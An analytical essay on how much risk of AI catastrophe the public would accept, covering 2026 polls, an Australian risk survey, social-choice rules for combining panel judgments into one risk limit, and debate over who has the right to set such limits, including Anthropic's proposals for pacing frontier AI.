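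The institute's main finding was that 78% of voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards, while 8% preferred no regulation. Support for some kind of federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, some of which the institute asked different parts of the sample. It presents this as evidence that support persists when the wording changes. That seems right, since even the lowest figure was well over twice the opposition. But the questions also described different policies, from national-security testing to compulsory standards, so the range reflects differences in policy as well as wording.

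In a cleaner test, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no rules specific to AI, but 38% did when the alternative came with safety requirements. The effect was larger for AI itself. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

These answers are consistent if most people rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The share who appear to want a ban still depends on which alternative the pollster supplies, and other polls on slowing AI vary just as much:

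| Poll of Americans in 2026 | Choice offered | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Agree or disagree: build no AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Slowing AI development would be good, or bad | 55% | 13% |
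| Politico/Public First, September | Pause development, or continue | 48% | 31% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

Polls support both the claim that four-fifths of Americans want to stop the most advanced AI until it is safe and the claim that only a fifth want a ban. The results differ partly because people tend to agree with statements presented without an opposing view, as the one behind the first figure was. The options also differ, since a slowdown is milder than a pause and a ban that lasts until researchers prove safety may be permanent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits most of the table.

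People also answer differently when caution means falling behind other countries. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 73% thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the reverse. In the Politico poll, however, almost half of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks. These results come from different groups and different questions. The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked which goal was more important, while the Politico poll asked whether to accept risks to keep the lead, and neither gave the size of the risks.

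Support for safeguards is very high in all these polls. The Quinnipiac poll found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. But the question did not specify what an off switch might cost, or how often one could fail and still count as guaranteed.

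The AI Policy Institute's mandatory standards also didn't specify an acceptable level of risk. They would require guardrails that prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from evading human control. No engineer can reduce the probability of either outcome to zero, so a regulator would have to decide what probability is acceptable. A voter who chose the standards might have had a limit of one in a thousand or one in a billion in mind.

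No company had agreed in advance to respond to the 2026 polls, as OpenAI had in its arrangement with the Collective Intelligence Project. Politicians may well pay attention to majorities this large. The polls show that voters want binding rules, but a regulator writing those rules would still need another source for the limits.

### How much risk people would accept

The closest thing to a public answer comes from Australia. In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, researchers at the University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, summarises three results that concern levels of risk:

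- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

The aviation result is hard to apply because AI has no equivalent of a flight. Noetel, a psychologist who worked on the survey, puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. If that limit applied to each person in the world once a year, it would allow AI to kill about 270 people a year. If it applied to each conversation with a chatbot, and people held a billion conversations a day, it would allow about 12,000 deaths a year. Respondents may have meant only that somebody should inspect AI as strictly as aircraft.

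Noetel compares the public's expectation with forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times as dangerous as flying. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so this implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI, or roughly five airliner crashes a day. The figure seems to be an average that spreads a possible catastrophe over many years. The forecasters think a catastrophe probably won't happen, but that it would kill vast numbers at once if it did. Advisers to American nuclear regulators thought that deaths in a single accident should count for more than the same number spread out. The Australian respondents may think so too, but a comparison of averages can't show whether they do.

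The question about a 1% risk is far more useful because it states both a probability and a benefit. It gives one point on the curve that a threshold study would produce. If everyone who did not refuse would have accepted the 1% risk, the median maximum acceptable risk for those benefits would be about 1%. If some were unsure, it would be lower. The question does not show whether the people who refused would have accepted a risk of 0.1%, one in a million, or none at all, and those answers would lead to very different safety frameworks.

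Even so, the result suggests that ordinary people would accept far less risk than some economic formulas allow. In the simplified calculation based on Growiec and Prettner's approach, a planner would accept an extinction risk of 13% or more for a tenfold rise in consumption. The two figures are not directly comparable because the benefits and harms differ, but half of the Australians refused a risk less than a tenth as large for benefits most people would consider enormous.

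The 1% result also seems hard to reconcile with the aviation one. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as high as 1 in 30 million, yet as many as half of the respondents may have been willing to take it. The two results may still be consistent, because people can expect high standards in general and make an exception for a very large benefit. But a regulator who used the aviation figure and one who used the 1% figure could both claim public support while making opposite decisions about almost any model.

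Support for the ten-year delay reveals less about tolerance than it seems to. Suppose again that AI brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if there is a catastrophe, and that waiting ten years would sacrifice a fifth of the benefit. The two choices are then worth:

release now = 0.95B − 0.05L

wait ten years = 0.995 × 0.8B − 0.005L

Waiting is better whenever the loss (L) is more than about 3.4 times the benefit (B). Someone who thinks the loss would be four times the benefit would accept a risk of up to 1 in 5 if there were no way to reduce it. That person would still support the delay, and so would someone whose limit is one in a million. The 80% could therefore include people with almost any tolerance for risk who are willing to wait when waiting makes the technology ten times safer.

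Noetel used the results to argue against the Australian Productivity Commission, a government advisory body that wanted AI-specific regulation only as a "last resort". The government had already announced plans for an AI Safety Institute when the article appeared in January 2026. Nothing suggests the government has adopted a limit based on the survey.

No published study appears to have asked a representative sample of the public to state the highest probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a given benefit. Researchers have asked this kind of question about self-driving cars and medical devices, which kill one or a few people at a time. Research on catastrophic AI risk has shown that many people would refuse a 1% chance and that large majorities want rules. Researchers have not yet asked about probabilities between zero and 1%, where a regulator would most need guidance.

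## How can differing answers become one decision?

Suppose a regulator asks five panellists for the highest yearly probability of an AI catastrophe each would accept in return for a stated benefit. They answer 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The regulator can enforce only one limit, so it needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's answers into one.

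The median is the middle answer, 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean adds the five answers and divides by five, which gives about 1 in 450. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root, which also gives 1 in 10,000. The results differ more if the boldest panellist says 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100 and the other answers stay the same.

| Rule | Boldest panellist says 1 in 100 | Boldest panellist says 1 in 10 |
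|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 450 | 1 in 50 |

The boldest panellist almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean. Even in the first column, the boldest answer makes up 90% of the total, and the two most cautious panellists could both switch to zero without visibly changing the result. The geometric mean multiplies the answers together, so a single panellist who refuses any risk makes the group's limit zero. That gives the panellist a veto nobody agreed to. With the median, a refusal counts only as the lowest answer.

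Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that averaging makes sense only if the choice of scale is not arbitrary. Averaging temperatures in Celsius and converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first, but averages of earthquake severity depend on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Averages of disaster probabilities also depend on the scale. A regulator could defend the arithmetic mean because expected deaths rise in proportion to probability, or the geometric mean because people seem to think about small risks in factors of ten. The median is the same on both scales because it needs only an order from low to high, so it also works when panellists answer in words such as "unlikely".

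The median also has a democratic justification. With an odd number of panellists, it is the only value that most of them consider not too high and most consider not too low. On factual questions it can also be accurate. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was 1,207 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List prove that the median becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that people judge independently and each has a better than even chance of not guessing too high, and of not guessing too low. Such proofs apply to acceptable risk only if the question has a true answer.

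A cautious regulator could choose a lower position in the ranking, such as the answer a quarter of the way up. Then fewer than a quarter of panellists would think the limit too loose. But this rule, by design, gives cautious answers more influence than less cautious ones, and somebody has to decide how much more. Whichever rule the regulator uses, it should publish all the answers, because five people who all said 1 in 10,000 would have the same median as the divided panel.

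### Why the median discourages exaggeration

Panellists who know how the answers will be combined may exaggerate theirs to get the result they want. Under the arithmetic mean, the panellist who wants 1 in 100 can get it by claiming to accept about 1 in 20. Under the geometric mean, the one who wants 1 in a million can get it by claiming to accept only 1 in 10 quadrillion. If both exaggerate, the result depends on who exaggerates more.

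Neither trick works on the median. The panellist who wants 1 in 100 is already above the middle answer, so raising their answer doesn't move the median. They could move it only by answering below it, which would pull the limit further from what they want.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, assumed that people have single-peaked preferences, so they like an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. He also assumed that they report only the favourite. He showed that any rule that treats everyone equally, never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, and never rewards a false report must take the median of the reports, sometimes with fixed ballots that the organisers add in advance. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters, so a unanimous panel's choice always wins.

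A regulator can add fixed ballots to make the result more cautious without giving panellists a reason to exaggerate. If it adds two ballots of zero to the five answers, the middle one of the seven is 1 in 100,000. If it adds four, the middle one of the nine is 1 in a million, which is the most cautious panellist's answer. The regulator has to choose these ballots before it sees the answers, or it could use them to pick the result.

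The guarantee depends on Moulin's assumptions. Someone might think a limit of 1 in 10,000 is the worst option because it would burden careful companies without preventing a disaster. If that person cannot get 1 in a million, they may prefer no limit and vote for that. The guarantee also depends on panellists caring only about the official result. If they expect ministers to look at all the answers and negotiate a compromise, giving an extreme answer may again help them get the result they want.

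Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, recommend median-based procedures for combining affected people's views on the thresholds an AI system must meet before deployment. They want the thresholds set at the start of development, before anyone knows how the system will score. They treat choosing what to measure as a separate problem, similar to electing a committee, where the measures should fairly represent different groups' concerns. They know of no work on rules for choosing the measures and thresholds together.

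### Choosing between options

Some panels choose between policies rather than numbers. AI developers already combine conflicting preferences between options when they train a model on human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model that scores new answers. When people disagree, the scores have to favour some people's preferences over others', even if the developer sees the training as purely statistical.

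Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, the usual training method ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option gets a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The rule favours options that nobody strongly dislikes, which can mean bland ones, and adding near-copies of an option can change which one wins.

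That weakness would matter to a risk panel. Suppose three of five members prefer releasing a model to holding it back, and two prefer the reverse. Releasing wins by 3 points to 2. The organisers then add "hold back, with a monthly review", which every member ranks just below holding back. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, holding back now wins by 7 points to 6, although no member has changed their preference between releasing and holding back. Majority votes between each pair of options avoid this problem, since releasing still beats both alternatives by three votes to two. However, they can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, unless members' preferences fit a single scale, such as from least to most cautious.

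Halpern and colleagues also describe ways to avoid a single ranking, such as training different models for groups with different views or showing users several answers. These methods suit questions about tone or politics, but they do not work for a catastrophic risk, because people who wanted a strict limit would still be exposed to the risk from the model that others had chosen.

### When a panel sets several limits

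Panels usually have to answer more than one question, and the answers may be connected. Suppose three panellists each set yearly limits, in chances per million, on the risk of a catastrophe from misuse, the risk of one from loss of control, and the two risks combined.

| Panellist | Misuse | Loss of control | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Omar | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Lena | 2 | 2 | 4 |
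| Median | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Each panellist's limits for the two sources add up to their overall limit, but the medians do not. A company with a risk of 3 from each source would meet the median overall limit but exceed the median limit for each source. Averages would work here (3, 3 and 6) because averaging preserves sums, but it does not preserve products. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its total output. The first two medians do not multiply to give the third, and neither do the averages. The same could happen with risk models that multiply the chances of each step in an attack.

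The organisers could ask only for the separate limits and calculate the total, or choose the consistent set of limits closest to what the panellists said. With either method, the group's answer to one question can depend on members' answers to other questions. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked, no rule can avoid this dependence, always give consistent results and meet four other modest conditions. The dependence means a panellist may be able to shift one result by misreporting their view on another question.

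*Thumb on the scale* (2026) shows how often this problem can arise in practice. A panel of AI judges rated entries in a wargame by giving each one a difficulty and a modifier that offset it. On one entry the difficulties differed widely, from 11 to 17, but the four pairs all implied a chance of success between 50% and 75%. In 307 of 378 cases, taking separate medians of the difficulties and the modifiers gave a different ruling from combining each judge's pair first. If a risk panel's members give answers that make sense only together, its organisers should likewise turn each member's answers into one limit before combining the limits.

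### When majorities contradict each other

The same problem arises with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a panel will approve a release only if the risk is below a certain limit and that limit is acceptable.

| Panellist | Is the risk below the limit? | Is the limit acceptable? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

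Every panellist is consistent, yet the panel accepts both reasons for releasing the model but rejects the release. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a stronger example. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each worker doubts a different one of three claims: that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each claim therefore has majority support, but all three workers vote against buying the device.

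List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can at once accept every consistent combination of views, treat all members alike and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

Separate panels of experts and citizens avoid the contradiction by settling the reasons first and basing the decision about release on them. The experts decide whether the risk is below the limit, and the citizens decide whether the limit is acceptable. The outcome may therefore be one that most citizens would have voted against. In the table, releasing the model overrules C, who objected only to the risk estimate. If C is a citizen with no special knowledge of the risk, this seems right, because in a direct vote on release a mistaken belief about the facts could block it.

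This defence assumes that people agree on which questions come first. List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Someone who is sure that a release would be wrong may infer that the estimate or the limit must be faulty, and may be right. The method also gives people a reason to vote dishonestly when they vote on both questions. B, who thinks the limit is too loose, can block the release by falsely saying that the risk is above it. Experts on a separate panel can do the same if they dislike the citizens' limit. To guard against this, organisers could have the experts settle their estimate before they learn the limit. They could also ask both panels what they think of the final decision. A large majority against it would be a reason to re-examine the premises, but would not automatically overrule them.

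The dilemma may be less common on real panels than the table suggests. It cannot arise if the members can be ordered in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then agrees with the middle member on every question. A panel on AI risk may come close to such an ordering, since people who doubt that a model is safe often also want a strict limit. In Field's survey, experts' hopes for AI went together with their beliefs about whether people could control it.

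Requiring larger majorities also prevents contradictions. If a group adopts only propositions with more than two-thirds support, it won't adopt three linked propositions that cannot all be true, because at least one member would have to believe all three. But the group may then adopt no position on some questions. It could also let a chair decide when votes conflict, subject to appeal, but members would then no longer have an equal say.

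### When averages overrule everyone

Replacing votes with probabilities and values does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a new model might lead companies to replace most office workers. Panellist A thinks this has a probability of 0.9 and would welcome it, valuing it at +100, and values a release without that change at −100. B gives it a probability of 0.1 and has the opposite values. Both value holding the model back at 0. They would expect from a release:

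A: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = +80

B: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 100 = +80

Both want the release. But a regulator who averages their beliefs and values separately gets a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0 for each outcome, so the expected value of release is 0. If release also cost each of them 10, say through higher electricity bills, each would still expect +70, but the regulator would calculate −10 and block a release that everyone on the panel supports.

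Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that the problem isn't limited to simple averages. They considered procedures that derive the group's beliefs only from members' beliefs, and its values only from members' values. If such a procedure also respects unanimous beliefs and never overrules a preference that everyone shares, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved a related result for a group whose decisions must be as consistent as those of an ideally rational individual. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the conflict persists even when the group's beliefs can take a more flexible form than a single set of probabilities.

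This seems to be a problem for dividing the work between panels, because a procedure that takes probabilities from experts and values from citizens can overrule a preference that everyone shares. The most common reply is that some unanimous preferences don't deserve respect. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect an influx of people and goods to sweep away the old way of life. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change little. At least one group is mistaken about what the bridge will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside decision-maker no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

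Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two men who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. Fighting makes sense to each man only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, and they cannot both be right. Gilboa and colleagues propose that society respect agreement only where everyone also agrees on the probabilities. They prove that this narrower requirement is met exactly when society's beliefs are a weighted combination of individuals' beliefs and its values are a weighted combination of their values.

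This reply is convincing for a shared risk. If A and B both accepted an expert estimate of 0.7, A would expect +40 and B would expect −40, so they would no longer agree. An organiser can test this by showing citizens the expert estimate and asking again whether they want the release. If they all still want it, the averages have probably missed something, such as a reason that cannot be expressed on the value scale. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for assuming that human values take the form of utilities to maximise. Someone who thinks it is wrong to endanger people without their consent may not hold that view as a number that can be averaged.

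A regulator should be more cautious about overriding a unanimous refusal than a unanimous wish to go ahead. If A and B swapped probabilities, each would expect −80 from the release, and a benefit of 10 to each would be enough for it to pass on the averages. Their reasons would conflict just as much as before, but a regulator who followed the averages would be imposing a danger on people who all object to it.

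Averaging experts' probabilities can mislead even when the experts agree. Mongin describes an urn in which few of the balls are white. Suppose one in ten are, and two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. Anyone who draws a white ball will think there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since the other person would have to have drawn one too. If both report 10%, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is certainly even. Averaging their answers would give 10%. An AI company that knows what its model can do and an intelligence agency that knows who would misuse it may be in a similar position, so they should share their evidence before anyone combines their estimates.

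Another problem with averaging probabilities is that the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after it accounts for new evidence. Suppose one expert gives a harm a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, and then a test result comes in that is ten times as likely if the model is dangerous than if it isn't. If the organiser averages the estimates and then updates the average, the chance is 77%. If each expert updates first, the average is 50%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 50% in either order. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that, under mild conditions, a group can stay rational as evidence arrives only if it combines values by ordinary averaging and beliefs geometrically. This is a good reason to pool experts' probabilities geometrically, although a single expert who says zero would again make the group's probability zero.

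### Finding out what the disagreement is about

If panellists still disagree after all this, what the organisers should do next depends on why. Some disagreements are factual. For example, one panellist may expect society to strengthen its defences before attackers can use a new model, while another does not. Further tests or a forecasting exercise may reduce this kind of disagreement.

Other disagreements are only about definitions. One panellist may accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from the whole industry, and another a risk of 1 in a million from each release. If companies release 100 models a year, these limits are almost the same. Panellists may also differ over whether "catastrophe" includes economic damage, or which baseline to use. Organisers can settle these points by asking everyone the same precise question, or two questions if both meanings matter.

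Moral disagreements, such as Ana and Tom's over how the loss compares with the benefit, may persist however much new evidence there is. To find out which kind of disagreement a panel has, an organiser could ask members what limit they would set, under an agreed definition, if the experts' estimate were exactly right. Any gap that remains is mostly moral. The test is imperfect because panellists may find it hard to put their own beliefs aside, but it would stop organisers from commissioning more research to settle an argument about values.

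### Living with moral disagreement

A regulator could replace the single limit with a band of tolerable risk, like the one in Britain's nuclear guidelines. The middle three of the original five answers would give a band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which would show the panel's disagreement better than a single figure. But the top of the band is a hundred times as high as the bottom, and many models may fall inside it. The officials who decide how far companies must reduce risks within the band would then, in practice, set the limit.

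A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as four votes out of five, before the group acts. Its effect depends on what happens by default when the group fails to agree. If four of the five must accept a risk before a company may impose it, the limit is 1 in 100,000. If four must reject a risk before the regulator may forbid it, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The same answers and the same majority give limits a hundred times apart, so a government makes much of the decision when it chooses the default.

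The case for a supermajority is stronger when a panel is judging whether a particular release is safe, because that question has a right answer even if nobody knows it yet. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) treats the choice of majority as a trade-off between rejecting good proposals and accepting bad ones. Suppose each of five reviewers independently approves a safe model 80% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time. If three votes are enough for approval, the panel approves the safe model about 94% of the time and the dangerous one about 16% of the time. Requiring four votes lowers those figures to about 74% and 3%.

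| Votes needed to approve | Safe models rejected | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.2% |

If safe and dangerous models are equally common, requiring four votes to approve a model is better than requiring three when approving a dangerous model is more than about 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Requiring unanimity is best only when approving a dangerous model is more than about 14 times as bad. If reviewers share training or briefing and make the same mistakes, requiring more votes adds less protection. The calculation also doesn't show how bad each kind of mistake is, which is again a question of values.

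Giving a veto to the people most exposed to a risk protects them from being outvoted by those who benefit. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments that must meet every stakeholder's own minimum standard. Sometimes every version of a system fails somebody's standard, but a mixture of versions meets them all, for example by sending some requests to a more cautious model. If no mixture does, Choo and colleagues conclude that the developer should redesign the system or add safeguards.

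That is a sensible response to a veto, and it might work well for ordinary failures. A mixture is much less reassuring against catastrophic misuse, because an attacker can keep trying until a request reaches the weaker model. A veto also gives great power to one person with an extreme limit, who could use it to bargain for something else. And nearly everyone is exposed to a risk such as an engineered pandemic, so there may be no clear group to hold the veto.

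Milder rules can also protect exposed people. Bachmann and colleagues question whether everyone should have equal weight when an AI system affects some people more than others, and suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide the weights. If the most cautious of the five panellists were also the most exposed and counted as three people, the median would move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead maximises total welfare within a cap on harm to any person or group, and tests this on people's preferences about matters such as kidney allocation. Somebody still has to choose the weights or the cap, and groups will have an incentive to claim they are unusually exposed.

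A panel can also publish a minority report. This takes little effort, preserves the dissenters' reasons in case they turn out to be right, and lets a regulator see whether they dispute the risk estimate or the limit. It doesn't change the decision, though, and a company that dislikes the majority's limit can quote the minority as evidence that the question is unsettled. The report is more useful if it also states what limit the dissenters would set and how many of them would accept the majority's limit anyway.

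People who disagree about principles may still agree on a rule. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observes that participants in legal disputes often settle on a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on deeper principles. One panellist may want to delay a model because the expected deaths outweigh the benefits, and another because nobody asked the people at risk. Both can support a rule that blocks release until outside testers show that the model does not help novices make a pathogen. Sunstein sees such agreements as a source of social stability and a way for people to show one another respect.

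This seems to clash with Mongin, who gives no weight to agreement without shared reasons. The two cases differ in whether the agreement depends on conflicting predictions. The citizens who agree on the bridge make conflicting predictions, so one group will find out it was wrong when the bridge opens. The two panellists can both want the testing rule while agreeing on exactly what it will do, so neither has to be wrong about the facts. A panel's organisers can therefore ask members whether they would still support a rule if the other side's forecast proved correct.

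Such an agreement may not hold in a new case. If a model helps novices only slightly, the panellist who weighs costs and benefits may approve it while the one who cares about consent may not, and they have no shared reasoning to settle the question. Agreement on vague principles is weaker still. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. The companies that promised in Seoul to avoid "intolerable" risks reached the abstract kind, so each had to decide what the word meant.

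Finally, a panel could set a limit that expires after a year or two. People who expect the evidence to support them may accept a limit they dislike if they know they can reopen the question. Expiry suits disagreements about facts, since new evidence may arrive before the deadline. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes thresholds that change over time, on the grounds that the appropriate level of risk depends on democratic norms and on how capable institutions are.

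An expiring limit does less to resolve moral disagreement, because the same people may return with the same views. It also gives companies a regular opportunity to lobby for a looser limit, and a business planning a large data centre needs to know the rules more than a year ahead. The old limit should stay in force until the panel agrees on a new one, because otherwise there could be no limit after it expires. A stricter limit may also come too late, because a developer cannot take back copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after publishing them.

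## Who has the right to set the level?

Every rule for combining a panel's answers leaves the organisers with decisions such as how large a majority to require and what to do if members cannot agree. Those decisions can change the limit a hundredfold, so it matters who has the right to make them. That question became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of several AI companies said the industry was moving too fast and asked governments to restrain it.

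### The quarrel over pacing AI

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to improve AI more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Donald Trump dismissed the calls and said the idea that AI would destroy the world was a "hoax". Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their own models, have a team verify the monitoring, and accept outside auditors and independent board oversight, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Trump called the pledges "morally binding".

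Amodei asked for a law on 30 November, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines its five parts. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) gives most of the details. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend that wait, and could halt a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

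Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, or even training inside a company, that poses an "unacceptable risk to the public". He also wants a well-defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret. That process would settle who can issue the order, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", a phrase that usually describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. This would be a strong objection to rules for all AI developers, but Mynavi News describes Amodei's principles as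 covering only companies at or near the frontier. In September, Trump had made nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders.

Capture is a more serious worry for the level of risk itself. Regulators who depend on companies for information, and sometimes for their next job, may gradually adopt the companies' idea of what is acceptable. This could happen even under a law that treated large and small firms fairly.

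### What could give anyone the right?

A decision is legitimate if the people who must obey it, or who are exposed to its risks, have reason to accept it even when they think it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about where that reason comes from.

One old answer is that the people exposed to a risk must consent to it. John Locke argued in 1689 that nobody can be put under another's political power without their own consent. Patients can refuse a medical treatment, but individuals cannot opt out of the risk of an engineered pandemic. If everyone had to agree first, one person could veto any AI system. In the Australian survey, half of respondents would have refused a 1% risk of catastrophe.

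The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a looser standard in 2003, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to drive. An AI company would have more trouble meeting this standard because it would have to show that people who have never used its products also benefit.

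Democratic authorisation rests on elections. Voters choose legislators, who give powers to officials, and voters can later remove those legislators. A citizen who dislikes a decision has still had a vote and will get another. The usual problem is that many steps can separate voters from a decision. American voters elected the Congress that told nuclear regulators to provide "adequate protection", but they had no direct part in choosing the 0.1% rule that followed.

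Supporters of fair procedure put less weight on who holds office. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that citizens disagree about justice itself, so they need a way of deciding that treats their opinions equally, as majority voting does. A lottery for panel seats also treats people equally, by giving each the same chance of selection. But fairness alone is not enough, because a coin toss is also fair and would be a poor way to set a risk limit.

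Finally, a decision might be legitimate because the people who make it tend to get it right. Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally justified if people would act better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. That is why passengers leave the flying to the pilot. The same reasoning would justify leaving factual forecasts to people with a record of accuracy, but nobody can build such a record for risk tolerances.

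### Developers

The main argument for letting a company set its own limits is that its staff understand the model better than any outsider and can act the same day. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks between Amodei's first essay and his second, during which Congress passed no new law. In that time, according to Newsweek, Anthropic postponed training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before each new model could do research to improve later ones.

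Amodei adds that good practices spread because recruits often choose Anthropic for a particular responsible policy, and rivals who lose those recruits become more interested in the policy. This probably happens with measures that are easy to copy. It is less likely with a strict risk limit, which might stop a company from selling its best product.

Karpf, a longstanding critic of technology executives, replies that moral concern and self-interest cannot be aligned. He notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. He points out in a fuller version of the argument, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Anthropic's monitors could not impose heavy penalties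 as bank supervisors can.

Amodei accepts much of this. He warned readers against relying on self-regulation alone, because a single company that doesn't regulate itself can endanger the public. But a developer's claim to set the level would be weak even if every rival behaved well. The developer receives the revenue, while strangers bear part of the risk. They have not consented to it and have no vote in the company's decisions.

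Lawsuits could make a company pay for the harm it causes, and Amodei wants existing liability law to stay in force. But no company could pay for the worst catastrophes. At $10 million a death, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives a company no more reason to avoid a million deaths than to avoid the much smaller number that would bankrupt it.

A developer still has to choose a level of acceptable risk as long as nobody else does, because releasing a model without a stated limit is also a choice about how much risk to accept.

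### Legislatures and regulators

Unlike companies and panels, elected governments can bind everyone in their territory and punish those who disobey. They can also weigh AI against other public concerns. Under the Frontier Act, a bill that six members of Congress introduced in July 2026, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN reports that the bill would scale its requirements to a company's revenue and resources, which would address part of Sacks's complaint.

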